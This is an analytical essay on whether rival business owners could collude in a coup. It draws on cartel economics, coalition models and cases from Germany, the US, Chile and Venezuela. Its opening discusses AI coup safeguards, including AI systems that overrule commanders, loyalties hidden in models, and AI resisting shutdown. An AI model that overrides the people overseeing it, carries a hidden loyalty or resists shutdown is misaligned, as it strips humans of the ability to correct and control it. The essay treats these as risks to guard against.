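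Safeguards against coups could also make other dangers worse. Sharing powerful AI is the simplest way to stop a few people from monopolising it, but this gives more people the chance to misuse it. Forethought proposes a compromise in which companies share general abilities such as strategic planning with the public where this is safe, and otherwise with many of their own staff, outside auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. A single national project might be easier to secure against theft and would have no domestic rival to race, but it would give whoever controlled it enormous power. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other risks. Naam thinks the proposed restrictions against misuse are themselves a step towards totalitarianism.

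To prevent a coup, a military AI system should refuse an illegal order even when a general insists that it is legal. But a system that can overrule its commanders is dangerous if its judgement is bad, and people who worry about misaligned AI usually want humans to be able to correct it or switch it off. Forethought acknowledges that people may be reluctant to trust machines with such decisions. One partial answer is to let AI systems refuse to take part in a coup but not resist being shut down. Plotters could then not use the systems as an army, and humans could still shut down a system that refused for the wrong reasons.

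Other safeguards help with both problems. An audit for hidden objectives could find a loyalty that a chief executive planted or a goal that nobody intended. Strong computer security makes it harder for insiders to tamper with a model and for outsiders to steal it.

A determined leader might remove many of these safeguards, but Forethought expects them to help because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Davidson and his co-authors also think that powerful people have good reason to support the safeguards while nobody knows who will be ahead, since each of them could end up under someone else's rule. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned that it could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* (2026). But leaders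 can issue such warnings without giving up much, and one whose company pulled far ahead would have much less reason to fear a rival's coup.

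## Whether rivals could hold a plot together

Business leaders plotting a coup would have to trust each other from their first conversation about it until long after it had succeeded, unless one of them had obedient machines and could act alone. Economists have worked out when rivals will keep an agreement that no court enforces, and when a small ruling group will stay together. This work covers most of what could go wrong inside a business coup, though it was not written about them.

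### Why small groups can act

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in large groups will not contribute to a common goal unless someone forces them to or rewards them for it. Whether members of a smaller group will contribute depends on how much each stands to gain.

A member of a group will pay the entire cost of a shared goal alone if that member's share of the benefit is greater than the cost. Suppose a government plans to nationalise property worth $40 billion, and stopping it would cost $3 billion. If four owners hold equal shares, each has $10 billion at stake, and any of them would pay the $3 billion. Olson called this a privileged group. If there are twenty owners, each has $2 billion at stake, so at least two have to pay together. In this intermediate group, members notice when one of them stops paying. They may reach an agreement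 by bargaining, but Olson saw no general way to predict whether they would. With a thousand owners, each has only $40 million at stake, and nobody would notice if one stopped paying. Olson called such a group latent and expected it to do nothing.

This helped Olson explain why American industries were so well represented in Washington. Most industries contained few companies, and their lobbying groups were small. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. But he thought that business as a whole was a latent group, as hard to organise as workers or farmers. He judged that neither the National Association of Manufacturers nor the Chamber of Commerce had disproportionate power compared with the main trade union federation or the doctors' association.

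Olson applied the same reasoning to class rule in *collective action* (2008), an article for an economics dictionary. If a government ran the country for the benefit of capitalists, every capitalist would gain, including those who had done nothing to put it in power. A typical capitalist would therefore leave the work to others. This is a good reason to doubt that a whole class would organise a coup, but it depends on there being many capitalists. If five companies owned half of an economy's assets, each would own a tenth on average and could expect about a tenth of any gain to owners. Business would then have a core small enough to act like one of Olson's intermediate groups, or even a privileged one.

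The gains from a coup would also differ from the gains from lobbying. Companies that lobby for a lower tax rate welcome anyone who will help, because one company's tax cut does not reduce another's. Olson called such groups inclusive. A group that fixes prices is exclusive, because its members divide a limited number of customers and each would like the others to disappear. Plotters would share some goals, such as a law against strikes, but only one company can have a monopoly on mobile phones and only one person can be president. These prizes make it easier to recruit owners, who cannot expect any if they stay out of the plot, but the plotters may also quarrel over them. Olson observed that each firm in an exclusive group is both a rival of the others and an "indispensable collaborator", so it can hold out for a larger share. A plotter would have even more bargaining power, because anyone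 who knows about the plot can end it by going to the police.

### How cartels last

The closest ordinary equivalent to a business plot is probably a cartel, in which rivals agree to keep their prices high. Courts will not enforce the agreement, and each member could gain by breaking it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the standard condition under which members will keep to it anyway.

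Suppose *n* companies sell the same product and have the same costs. If they all charge the high price, they make a total profit of *π* each year and divide it equally, so each gets *π*/*n*. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to a company today. If *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar the year after is worth 81 cents. A company that always stays loyal to the cartel therefore expects profits worth

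(*π*/*n*) × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = (*π*/*n*) × 1/(1 − *δ*).

If it charges slightly less than the others, it takes all the customers and almost the whole profit *π* for one year. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Loyalty pays if

(*π*/*n*) × 1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *π*.

Dividing both sides by *π* and multiplying them by 1 − *δ* gives 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *δ*, which is the same as

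*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two companies can therefore sustain a cartel if each values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. The minimum rises to 80% for five companies and 90% for ten.

For example, if the cartel makes $100 million a year and *δ* is 0.9, each of five members gets $20 million a year, which is worth $200 million in all. This is more than the $100 million a member could make by cheating. With twenty members, each would get $5 million a year, worth only $50 million, so each would rather cheat.

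By this standard, competition is a weak barrier to collusion. A company that can borrow and lend at 5 percent a year has a discount factor of about 0.95, which is just enough for a cartel of twenty. But the condition shows only that a cartel could last. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that economic theory gives little guidance on whether the companies in a particular industry will reach such an understanding.

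They also show that collusion is harder when companies are unequal or innovate quickly. A company with only 10 percent of a market needs a discount factor of 0.9 even with only one rival, because it gets little from the cartel and could win the other 90 percent by cheating. Rapid innovation makes the cartel's future less valuable. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that one of two equal companies makes a breakthrough that drives the other out of business, the discount factor they need rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. If the chance is 50 percent, no cartel can last.

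### Why a coup is harder than a cartel

Members of a cartel stay loyal because they will meet in the same market again and can punish each other there. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that two equal companies that compete only once every *T* years can stay loyal only if *δ*ᵀ ≥ 1/2, where *δ* is the yearly discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.95, they could stay loyal if they met every thirteen years, but not if they met every fourteen. A coup happens once, so the plotters would have no later meeting at which to punish a defector.

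The US government has used this reasoning against vaccine suppliers. It bought in bulk, which made each auction more valuable and auctions less frequent, so a bidder had more to gain from undercutting the others and less to fear from retaliation. Plotters have an even stronger incentive to betray each other, because the prize is a whole state and there is no later round in which to punish betrayal.

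The plotters could not punish an informer anyway, because they would probably be in prison, and the informer might already be trying to buy their factories. In a cartel, by contrast, a company that discovers cheating can retaliate by cutting its prices the next day.

Tacit collusion would not let plotters avoid leaving evidence either. Companies can keep prices high without talking, because each can see what the others charge and respond. The nearest political equivalent is the fall in investment that Block described, which may bring down a government but does not determine who replaces it. To replace a government, plotters have to decide who will do what and when, and someone can record those conversations.

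Cartels can also survive suspicion better than plots can. If a company loses sales and cannot tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has fallen, it can start a price war that lasts just long enough to deter cheating, then return to the high price. A plotter who suspects that someone has talked has no such temporary response, and the safest choice may be to go to the police first. Competition authorities exploit the same fear when they waive penalties for the first cartel member to confess.

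Failure also costs far more. Let *p* be the chance that the coup succeeds if everyone stays loyal, *G* what success is worth to one member, *L* what that member loses if it fails, and *B* the reward for informing. Loyalty pays if

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* ≥ *B*.

An owner with a fortune of $20 billion might stand to gain another $10 billion from a coup with a 60 percent chance of success, but lose everything if it failed. The expected gain is $6 billion and the expected loss is $8 billion, so the owner should refuse to take part even if the government pays nothing for information. By contrast, members of a cartel that breaks up may be fined, but they usually keep their companies.

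A threat to all property changes this calculation. If the government is about to take the owner's $20 billion anyway, he no longer has to be cautious to protect it, and a 60 percent chance of saving it is worth $12 billion. Prison is still a deterrent, but he now has much more reason to join. However, the government can offer to leave an informer's property alone. If he sees a 40 percent chance that it would keep this promise, informing is worth $8 billion, and he may stay loyal to the plot. At 80 percent, informing is worth $16 billion, and he would do better to go to the police.

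The plot therefore depends partly on whether its members have more faith in the coup than in the government's promises. A government that has just announced that it will nationalise everything will struggle to convince anyone that it will make an exception, but one that attacks a single owner and leaves the others alone, as Putin's did with Khodorkovsky, is easier to believe.

These calculations assume owners care only about money and avoiding prison. Olson noted that social pressure is an important incentive in small groups, so an owner might stay silent to avoid betraying friends. Others would report a coup because they thought it was wrong, however much they stood to gain from it.

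### The arithmetic of secrecy

Even members who would gain more by staying loyal might talk out of fear, conscience or carelessness. Let *q* be the probability that any one member reveals the plot. If the members decide independently, the chance that all *n* stay silent is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.1, a plot of five stays secret with probability 0.59, and a plot of twenty with probability 0.12.

| Members | Discount factor a cartel needs | Chance of secrecy if *q* is 0.1 | Chance of secrecy if *q* is 0.2 |
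|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The values of *q* are invented, and the formula makes the strong assumption that each member's decision to inform is independent of the others'. Plotters hear the same news and often come from the same circles, so they are likely to stay loyal or lose their nerve together. The formula can therefore make large plots look more fragile than they are. Suppose there is an even chance that the plot goes smoothly and nobody informs, and an even chance that it goes badly and each member informs with probability 0.2. The average chance that a member informs is still 0.1, but a plot of twenty now stays secret with probability 0.51 instead of 0.12.

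It can also make them look safer. Members of a large plot know that somebody will probably talk, which gives each of them a reason to talk first, so *q* may rise with *n*. The risk of a leak also grows over time. If each of five members has a 10 percent chance of informing in any given month, the plot has only about a 4 percent chance of staying secret for six months. The formula also leaves out the people who refuse to join, and the assistants, drivers and bankers who notice something odd. But a leak does not always end a plot, because the government may not believe the informer.

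### Dividing a captured state

If the coup succeeds, each winner has to worry that the others will get rid of him, since every expulsion leaves more for the survivors. But the ruling group need not shrink until one person is left, as Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) showed in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, which appeared in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

In their model, nobody can make a binding promise, any group with more than half of the power can expel the rest, and those expelled can never return. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would gain by doing so. Members of a subgroup have to consider whether they might be expelled next.

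In a junta whose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two hold a majority of the total of 12 and could expel the third. But if the members with 3 and 4 expelled the strongest, the one with 4 would hold more than half of the remaining 7 and could then expel the one with 3. In any other pair, the stronger member would also have a majority and could expel the weaker. The weaker member of each possible pair therefore refuses to join in an expulsion, and all three stay. For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

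If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the total rises to 22, so a majority needs more than 11. The three weaker members have 12 between them, which is enough to expel the strongest, and they already know that they can rule together safely. The strongest member could try to win over one or two of them, but would hold more than half of the power in any such group, so the new partners could not stop a second expulsion. The three weaker members therefore stay together and expel the strongest.

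If each company's power after a coup matched its size, a market leader in this position would have good reason to stay out of a plot with three smaller rivals, or to report it. If the leader were slightly larger, with a power of 13 out of a total of 25, it could expel all three rivals, so they would have good reason to stay out. A plot among unequal companies can therefore fail before it starts because some of them foresee that they could be expelled.

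Companies of nearly equal size may also expel one another. If five of them took over a state, three could expel the other two and then stay together. Groups of four and six have the same problem. Seven would hold together, because expelling anyone takes at least four members, and no group of four, five or six would last. Two people are the most likely to keep a secret, but two rivals cannot safely share power unless they are exactly equal. A group of three may be the most dangerous, because it has a fairly good chance of keeping a secret and its members can share power afterwards.

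Making expulsion harder can leave the weak less safe. Suppose expelling someone takes more than two-thirds of the power, perhaps because defending a position is easier than attacking one. If three members have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, the two strongest have 9 out of 12, enough to expel the weakest. The stronger of the two would then have only five-ninths of the remaining power and could not expel the other, so neither risks being next. Simple majority rule would have protected the weakest member, because the strongest could have expelled the remaining one afterwards, giving that member a reason not to join in.

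The model assumes that everyone knows how powerful everyone else is. Market share is a poor guide to power after a coup, because a company with half of a market may have no influence over soldiers, who tend to join whichever side they expect to win. If the plotters need a general, he may turn out to hold more than half of the power. Business leaders can also lose their allies quickly, as Pedro Carmona did in Venezuela in 2002, when his government collapsed within two days.

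Plotters could try to make their promises more believable. Myerson (2008), in *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader who answers to nobody will struggle to recruit supporters, because they cannot trust him to reward them once he is in power. He can recruit more of them if they form a court or council that is able to bring him down. Business leaders already work under a similar arrangement, in which a board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, but a board relies on the law to enforce its decisions. After a coup, the council's members would need armed supporters to enforce theirs.

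Rulers have good reason to fear the people who put them in power. Myerson cites Milan Svolik's finding that how long an authoritarian regime lasts may depend mainly on how vulnerable its leader is to his inner circle. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin's survey of research on dictatorships, lists palace coups and the breakdown of the ruler's coalition among the threats he faces. It also discusses why dictators give loyalists jobs that require competence. A business leader who was useful during the coup might therefore lose his influence to someone more obedient.

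### Where rivalry makes a difference

Most of these difficulties would face any group of plotters, including officers who had never competed in business, but rivalry between companies adds to some of them. It makes secrecy harder because rivals have more to gain from informing on each other. If it doubles each member's chance of informing from 10% to 20%, a plot of twenty has almost no chance of staying secret, while a plot of three still has about a 50% chance. Rivalry does not prevent owners from wanting a coup if they all expect to lose their property, and it has little to do with whether soldiers would obey them.

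Rivalry also makes it harder to share power, but rivalry alone need not prevent joint rule. The chiefs of Argentina's army, navy and air force distrusted each other, yet they governed through three-man juntas for most of the period from 1976 to 1983. However, they already commanded troops, whom business leaders would have to win over.

Competition therefore protects a state well against a conspiracy of the whole business class, but much less against three owners who expect to lose everything and who each need the other two to rule.

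## Business leaders who backed a seizure of power by others

Business leaders who leave the governing to someone else don't have to share control of a captured state among themselves. In Germany in 1933 and Chile in 1973, some gave money or other help to people who controlled soldiers or police. In Venezuela in 2002, rebel officers let the head of a business federation take the presidency. A retired general alleged that American financiers plotted in 1933–34 to take power with an army of veterans. Useful questions about each case are what the owners feared, which of them acted together, which stayed out, who had the troops, and whether business leaders kept any influence over the new rulers.

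### Germany before Hitler became chancellor

The coal and steel companies of the Ruhr, in western Germany, had long-standing grievances against the democratic Weimar Republic. *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists* (Schönbach, 2024) emphasises two. The first dated from the revolution of 1918–19, when workers' councils called for the expropriation of banks and industry, and employers made concessions to the unions that they later wanted to take back. The second was the Treaty of Versailles, which ended a very profitable arms business by limiting the army to 100,000 men and banning tanks, submarines and combat aircraft. Even in the better years of the 1920s, iron and steel output reached only about 60 percent of its 1913 level, while the steelmaker Hoesch had to use 80 percent of its capacity to break even. The Depression made all of this worse, and in November 1932 the Communists won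 almost 17 percent of the vote.

The Ruhr companies were rivals, but they had an efficient way of raising political money together. Kukuck's *Fritz Springorum und die Hoesch AG 1920* describes the Ruhrlade, a private club of leading industrialists that first met in January 1928. Fritz Springorum, who ran Hoesch, was its treasurer. The steel companies paid in proportion to their output, at about 1.11 marks a tonne in 1928, so they didn't have to bargain over who would pay for the next election. Kukuck estimates that Springorum handled at least 3.3 million marks between 1928 and March 1933. The coal companies had their own levy of 12 pfennigs a tonne, which Schönbach calculates would have raised more than 10 million marks a year. These levies largely solved the free-rider problem that Olson described.

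The Ruhrlade's members found it harder to agree on how to spend the money. Paul Reusch, who ran the steel and engineering company Gutehoffnungshütte, detested Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the conservative German National People's Party, and threatened to stop paying if the right-wing parties did not work together. In 1932 the government gained control of Vereinigte Stahlwerke, the largest German steel company, by buying a large block of mining shares from the speculator Friedrich Flick at an inflated price. Reusch and Springorum thought this was a step towards state socialism. Albert Vögler, who ran Vereinigte Stahlwerke, had an interest in the deal, and the quarrel split the Ruhrlade.

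About three months before Hitler became chancellor, several of these business leaders planned a joint political fund that would have given him no money. On 19 October 1932, Vögler, Gustav Krupp, Carl Friedrich von Siemens and others met an official of Chancellor Franz von Papen's government in Berlin. Papen wanted to support parties that were not radical and would not join a coalition between the Nazis and the Catholic Centre Party. The industrialists intended to collect two million marks.

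In November, a petition from the Keppler circle asked President Paul von Hindenburg to entrust the government to the leader of the largest national group, which meant Hitler. Wilhelm Keppler, a Nazi from a chemical company, had gathered this group of businessmen at Hitler's suggestion to advise the party on economics. Most were not very important in German business. Fritz Thyssen, the chairman of Vereinigte Stahlwerke's supervisory board, was the only major Ruhr industrialist who signed. Reusch refused in writing, though a banker who had signed told the president's office that Reusch, Springorum and Vögler fully agreed with the petition but did not want to be seen taking part in politics.

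Vögler was the only source for that claim about Reusch and Springorum. Kukuck cannot establish whether he was repeating private remarks or had made them up. But the state by then controlled Vögler's company, so he had good reason to want the next chancellor to look favorably on him and other industrialists.

### How much money the Nazis received

The historian Henry Ashby Turner argued in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985) that big business was divided and gave the Nazis little money before 1933. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he found that the party's rise was funded mainly by its members and sympathisers, and that most business money went to its right-wing rivals. Many industrialists distrusted the party because it attacked capitalism in its campaigns and called for heavy state intervention in the economy.

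Turner also edited the memoirs of Otto Wagener, who headed the party's economic policy section. Wagener wanted to tax the well-to-do to pay for new jobs, and he recalled Hitler telling him to keep such plans secret. According to Wagener, Hitler said of business leaders that "we will not conquer the Wilhelmstrasse against their opposition", referring to the street where the chancellor had his office. Wagener wrote this without notes in a British internment camp in 1946, so the exact words are doubtful. If he remembered the gist correctly, Hitler cared more about avoiding business leaders' opposition than about getting their money.

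Schönbach thinks Turner and most later historians are wrong. He traces about 665,000 marks from the Ruhr to the Nazis in 1932, including 185,800 from the industrialist Otto Wolff and roughly 100,000 from Flick. He compares this sum with the 1.92 million marks the party's national leadership received in membership fees. He puts the donations at 34 percent of the fees in one place and around 60 percent in another, but his own figures work out to 35 percent.

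Schönbach also estimates that the party spent 34 million marks that year, so the donations he can trace would have covered only about 2 percent of its spending. He believes that only very rich people could have supplied the rest during a depression. Actual donations were probably higher than the traceable ones, because donors wanted secrecy. In 1934 the chairman of the coal owners' association warned a Nazi treasurer that any count would be misleading, since some of the money had come with a promise of confidentiality. But this does not show that secret donors filled the whole gap, since ordinary supporters could also have filled it, as Turner argues.

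Some of Schönbach's evidence is weaker than he suggests. The retired coal magnate Emil Kirdorf is said to have rescued Hitler with 100,000 marks in 1927, about as much as the party's budget for the year. Schönbach counts three independent sources for this story, but two of them, Joseph Goebbels and Albert Speer, had heard it from Hitler. Thyssen arranged for an employers' association to give the party 100,000 marks for the elections of spring 1932, but the association's head objected so strongly that Thyssen had to repay it himself.

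Schönbach's own sources also show that not all leading industrialists supported Hitler. Walther Funk, a go-between who collected money from industry for the Nazis, told Allied investigators in 1945 that Krupp, Reusch and Peter Klöckner had kept their distance in 1931 and 1932, and he listed Thyssen, Vögler, Springorum and several coal executives as supporters. One of the supporters he named, Hermann Kellermann, sat on the board of Reusch's company, so the split did not simply follow the rivalries between companies. Funk may have been wrong about some of them, since Springorum had signed an election appeal for Papen's government only weeks before the November petition.

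### The meeting of 20 February 1933

Hindenburg lawfully appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, at the head of a coalition with the German National People's Party. Hitler seized power over the following weeks by using the office to remove the limits on its authority. Business leaders helped pay for the election campaign during those weeks.

On 16 February, Hermann Göring, the president of the Reichstag, invited Krupp by telegram to hear Hitler explain his policies. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal later published the telegram, along with a report of the speeches that prosecutors found in Krupp's private correspondence. About 25 industrialists attended, including Georg von Schnitzler, a board member of the chemical company IG Farben. In *Georg von Schnitzler on Hitler's Appeal to Leading German Industrialists* (1945), he recalled that his invitation gave no purpose for the meeting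 and that Hitler talked mainly about the danger of communism.

Hitler also told his guests that private enterprise "cannot be maintained in the age of democracy". An American prosecutor read out the line at Nuremberg, according to a transcript on the history website PHDN. Göring then asked for money. He said industry would find the sacrifice easier if it realised that the election on 5 March "would surely be the last one for the next ten years", and probably for the next hundred. Krupp wrote in notes published by the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he had thanked Hitler on behalf of the guests and agreed that business could flourish only in a politically strong state. Krupp headed the national federation of German industry and, by Funk's account, had previously kept away from the Nazis.

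After Hitler left, the banker Hjalmar Schacht proposed an election fund of three million marks. The Ruhr companies were to provide one million, 60 percent from coal and 40 percent from steel, and they divided the steel share by their usual formula. Schönbach counts the whole million as money for the Nazis. But Kukuck, who cites the same letter from Springorum to Reusch, reports that a quarter of it was for Hitler's conservative coalition partners, and that Springorum had pressed for them to get a share. Recorded contributions from business as a whole came to 2,071,000 marks, though Goebbels claimed the full three million arrived.

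Reusch was abroad and missed the meeting. He had refused to sign the November petition and still opposed making Hitler chancellor in January. He paid his share of the fund, 34,271 marks. His company's books show a transfer to Springorum's account on 2 March, two days after an emergency decree suspended freedom of the press and freedom of assembly.

If the guests believed Göring, they were rivals who jointly financed the end of free elections, which would be enough to refute the strong form of the claim that competition prevents collusion. It is hard to know whether they did. Some may have taken his remark as a boast, or have hoped that the conservatives in the cabinet would restrain Hitler, who had assured them that he would not change the cabinet's members. The request for money also came from a government in office, and the guests might have been afraid to refuse it. Schacht, not the industrialists,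 named the sum. The meeting is therefore much stronger evidence that rivals will jointly fund a dictatorship than that they can plot one together.

The Nazis supplied the force, using their own storm troopers and, after January, the Prussian police, whom Göring controlled. On 23 March, parliament gave the cabinet power to make laws without it. In May the new government destroyed the unions, and rearmament later brought the companies large orders. But Kukuck finds that Springorum's political influence declined under the dictatorship, although he received a seat in the powerless Reichstag. Thyssen broke with Hitler and fled in 1939, then spent much of the war in Nazi custody.

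### The alleged plot against Roosevelt

In 1933, President Roosevelt alarmed wealthy American bondholders when he took the country off the gold standard, because inflation could wipe out the value of their bonds. Smedley Butler, a retired Marine major general who was popular with veterans, later claimed that some of these bondholders had tried to recruit him to take over the government.

Butler testified on 20 November 1934, in a closed session of a House committee led by John McCormack and Samuel Dickstein. He said Gerald MacGuire, a Wall Street bond salesman, had visited him repeatedly since the summer of 1933. According to JTA's *Charge Coup Fund to Wall St Broker*, a news report of the time, MacGuire offered Butler the leadership of a new fascist party and enormous sums to make speeches in favour of the gold standard. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Stone describes the planned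 organisation as an American version of the Croix-de-Feu, a French league of war veterans. In Butler's account, half a million veterans would march on Washington, and Roosevelt would become a figurehead while a new official did the real work of governing.

Butler said he had also met one of MacGuire's backers, Robert Sterling Clark, an heir to the Singer sewing machine fortune. Clark supposedly told Butler that he had $30 million and would spend half of it to save the other half. Clark had enough at stake to pay the whole cost alone, as at least one member does in what Olson called a privileged group.

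Wikisource's *McCormack-Dickstein Committee* reproduces the committee's hearings, in which Paul Comly French, a journalist Butler had asked to investigate, supported Butler's account. MacGuire also testified and denied that he had proposed a coup. On 24 November the committee published a preliminary statement that left out some of the people and groups Butler had named. JTA reported that the statement contained only corroborated testimony and that Dickstein would not say what might come out later.

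The U.S. House of Representatives' *Investigation of Nazi and Other Propaganda* (1935), the committee's final report, was mostly about Nazi groups, which Congress had set up the committee to investigate. It also concluded that certain people had discussed and planned a fascist organisation in the United States, and that they might have gone ahead when their backers thought the time was right. The committee said it had verified Butler's important statements, except his claim that MacGuire had directly proposed creating the organisation, and that MacGuire's letters to Clark from Europe supported this claim too. The committee never questioned Clark, and nobody was prosecuted.

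Writers disagree about the plot because nearly all the evidence connecting MacGuire to important financiers comes from what he told Butler and French. Archer (1973), in *The Plot to Seize the White House*, thinks that the conspirators may have been too powerful to bring to justice, and that newspapers hostile to Roosevelt ridiculed Butler to protect them. *Smedley Butler Business Plot Part II* is more sceptical, pointing out that the plot never materialised and that Butler's testimony remains the only significant evidence for it. The historian Arthur Schlesinger accepted that MacGuire had some such scheme in mind but doubted that the republic was in much danger. Butler's biographer Hans Schmidt believed Butler but suspected that MacGuire might have been misleading both Butler and the backers.

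MacGuire had an obvious reason to exaggerate his backing, since he was being paid to win over veterans and Butler would have wanted to know who was behind him. Butler would also have been an odd choice for serious financiers, because he had publicly supported the veterans who marched on Washington in 1932 to demand early payment of their bonuses.

Even if Butler's account was accurate, the evidence firmly implicates only one rich man. It does not show that the heads of rival companies had agreed to overthrow Roosevelt, so it cannot refute the claim that competition prevents them from jointly seizing power. It does suggest how such a plot could fail. The backers needed a popular soldier, and the one they approached told a journalist and then Congress about the plot, without any reward from the government.

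### Chile: strikes that preceded a coup

Business owners in Chile faced a far more immediate threat. Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970 and nationalised the copper mines the next year. His government bought most of the banks and took control of hundreds of factories, often after workers had occupied them.

Many owners of large Chilean companies were also related to each other. Zeitlin, Ewen and Ratcliff (1974), in *"New Princes" for Old?*, studied who controlled the 37 largest non-financial companies in Chile in the mid-1960s. They traced marriages and other family ties among shareholders and found that groups of related families controlled almost all of the many companies that had seemed to have no dominant owner and so to be controlled by their managers. Two companies that compete for customers may not be very serious rivals if the same family owns both. The study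 describes ownership before Allende took office, so it can help explain why owners could unite, but it is not evidence that they plotted.

Foreign companies became involved before Allende was inaugurated. The American company ITT owned most of the Chilean telephone company and expected to lose it. In 1970 ITT offered the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) money to support Allende's conservative opponent, according to *Covert Action in Chile, 1963–1973*, a 1975 report by the US Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies. The CIA declined to handle the money but advised ITT on how to deliver it, and ITT gave the campaign about $350,000. Other American companies together gave roughly as much.

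After Allende came first in the election, a CIA official asked ITT whether American companies could damage the Chilean economy by delaying credit and deliveries. An ITT executive, Edward Gerrity, told the company's chief executive that he did not see how ITT could persuade the other companies to go along. This is a rare record of a company considering a joint plan against a government and expecting others not to join. Gerrity doubted the plan would work but seems not to have worried that another company would report it, perhaps because a US agency had proposed it.

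Chilean owners had more success. In October 1972, truck owners went on strike because they feared the government would create a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, doctors, lawyers and engineers joined them, and the main associations of manufacturers and large farmers supported the strike. It lasted almost a month and ended only after Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet. Many of the truckers owned only one truck. In Olson's terms they were a latent group, but their trade associations could organise them openly and put pressure on anyone who kept driving.

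The truck owners struck again in late July 1973 and were still on strike when the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September. The Church Committee found that the CIA had spent about $8 million in Chile between the 1970 election and the coup. The US government had not approved money for the strikers, but some of the private groups it funded supported them. In November 1972 the CIA learned that one group had passed $2,800 to strikers, against the agency's rules. The CIA rebuked the group but gave it more money the following month. The committee found no evidence that the United States had taken a direct part in the coup.

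The strikes alone do not prove that business leaders had agreed on a coup, since many strikers may have wanted Allende to change his policies or resign. The best evidence of an agreement comes from Orlando Sáenz, who then headed the manufacturers' association. He later told interviewers that leading businessmen had met in Viña del Mar in September 1971, concluded that Allende's government had to be brought down, and raised money abroad. He was recalling these events many years later, but if his memory is accurate, owners from different companies colluded against a government that threatened them all, two years before the coup. His account of the meeting does not show that they already planned to have the army bring the government down.

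The armed forces made the final decision and kept power for themselves. General Augusto Pinochet ruled until 1990. His government returned most of the seized factories to their owners but kept the largest copper mines. It also cut import tariffs from an average of more than 90 percent to 10 percent by 1979, and many manufacturers went bankrupt. Importers and manufacturers had opposed Allende together despite their usual disagreement over tariffs. Pinochet's economists settled that disagreement after the coup, when manufacturers could no longer vote against him or safely go on strike.

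### Venezuela: two days in the presidential palace

In November 2001, President Hugo Chávez issued 49 laws by decree. One made it easier for the government to take over unused farmland, and another increased state control of the oil industry. Fedecámaras, the main Venezuelan business federation, called a one-day national strike in December. Its president, Pedro Carmona, formed an unusual alliance with the country's largest union confederation, whose leader, Carlos Ortega, was fighting Chávez for control of the unions.

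The two organisations called another strike in April 2002, after Chávez dismissed managers of the state oil company on television. On 11 April a huge march turned towards the presidential palace, and gunmen killed about 19 people, including supporters of both sides. Senior military officers then refused to obey Chávez and took him prisoner. The next afternoon Carmona took the oath as president and issued a decree that dissolved the legislature and the supreme court, cancelled the 49 laws and removed the attorney general.

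Carmona had no troops of his own, and the decree quickly lost him the support of allies who did. Ortega got nothing in the new government and stayed away. Carmona gave the defence ministry to an admiral, although he owed his position largely to the army. On 13 April the head of the army, General Efraín Vásquez Velasco, demanded that he restore the legislature. A paratroop commander, Raúl Baduel, had already refused to recognise him, and the presidential guard retook the palace while Chávez's supporters filled the streets around it. Carmona resigned that night, and Chávez was back in office before dawn.

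It is unclear how many business leaders had agreed to this beforehand. Carmona has said that officers asked him to take over once Chávez was in custody, and that he was not part of a plot. Hundreds of people signed a document at his inauguration, but some later claimed they had thought it was an attendance list. Business leaders had acted together against Chávez in the strike, but strikes are an open form of pressure, and supporting one does not prove that someone had agreed to abolish the legislature.

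The collapse of Carmona's government fits Acemoglu and colleagues' model of ruling coalitions fairly well. Carmona was the weakest member of his own coalition, because the officers could remove him but he could not remove them. Some of the officers and politicians who opposed Chávez had expected to share power rather than hand it all to Carmona, and he could have kept more allies by leaving the legislature in place. Dissolving it gave them good reason to think that they would lose power next.

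### What the cases have in common

In Germany, Chile and Venezuela, business leaders acted together after years of conflict with unions or the government, and in Chile and Venezuela they had good reason to fear for their property. This supports the view that a shared threat can overcome rivalry. None of the cases shows rivalry between companies preventing a coup that owners otherwise wanted. The German industrialists argued about party politics, personalities and the state's purchase of a steel company, but most of those at the meeting then agreed to pay a shared bill.

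They also did much of their organising in the open. The Ruhr companies had levies, the Chilean truckers had trade associations, and Carmona had a national federation. None of these existed to overthrow a government, so members could take part without trusting each other with a dangerous secret. The earlier calculations about informers do not apply to strikes and campaign funds, which can weaken a government or strengthen its enemies long before anyone plans an arrest. Secrecy became important only for the final step, which officers or party leaders took.

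Business leaders who wait to see which side is winning, like the soldiers in Davidson's account of coups, are not much use to a plot at the beginning, but they can help a new regime survive. Several German industrialists who had kept away from Hitler in 1932 helped pay for his campaign once he was chancellor. Louis Bonaparte also attracted more support from business owners as he came to look like the strongest candidate for order.

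Those who commanded armed force decided who would rule. Hitler and Pinochet kept power, while officers made Carmona president and then removed him. A few other business leaders have governed for longer after a coup, as in Hawaii in 1893. Most who backed someone else's seizure of power lost their ability to oppose the government.

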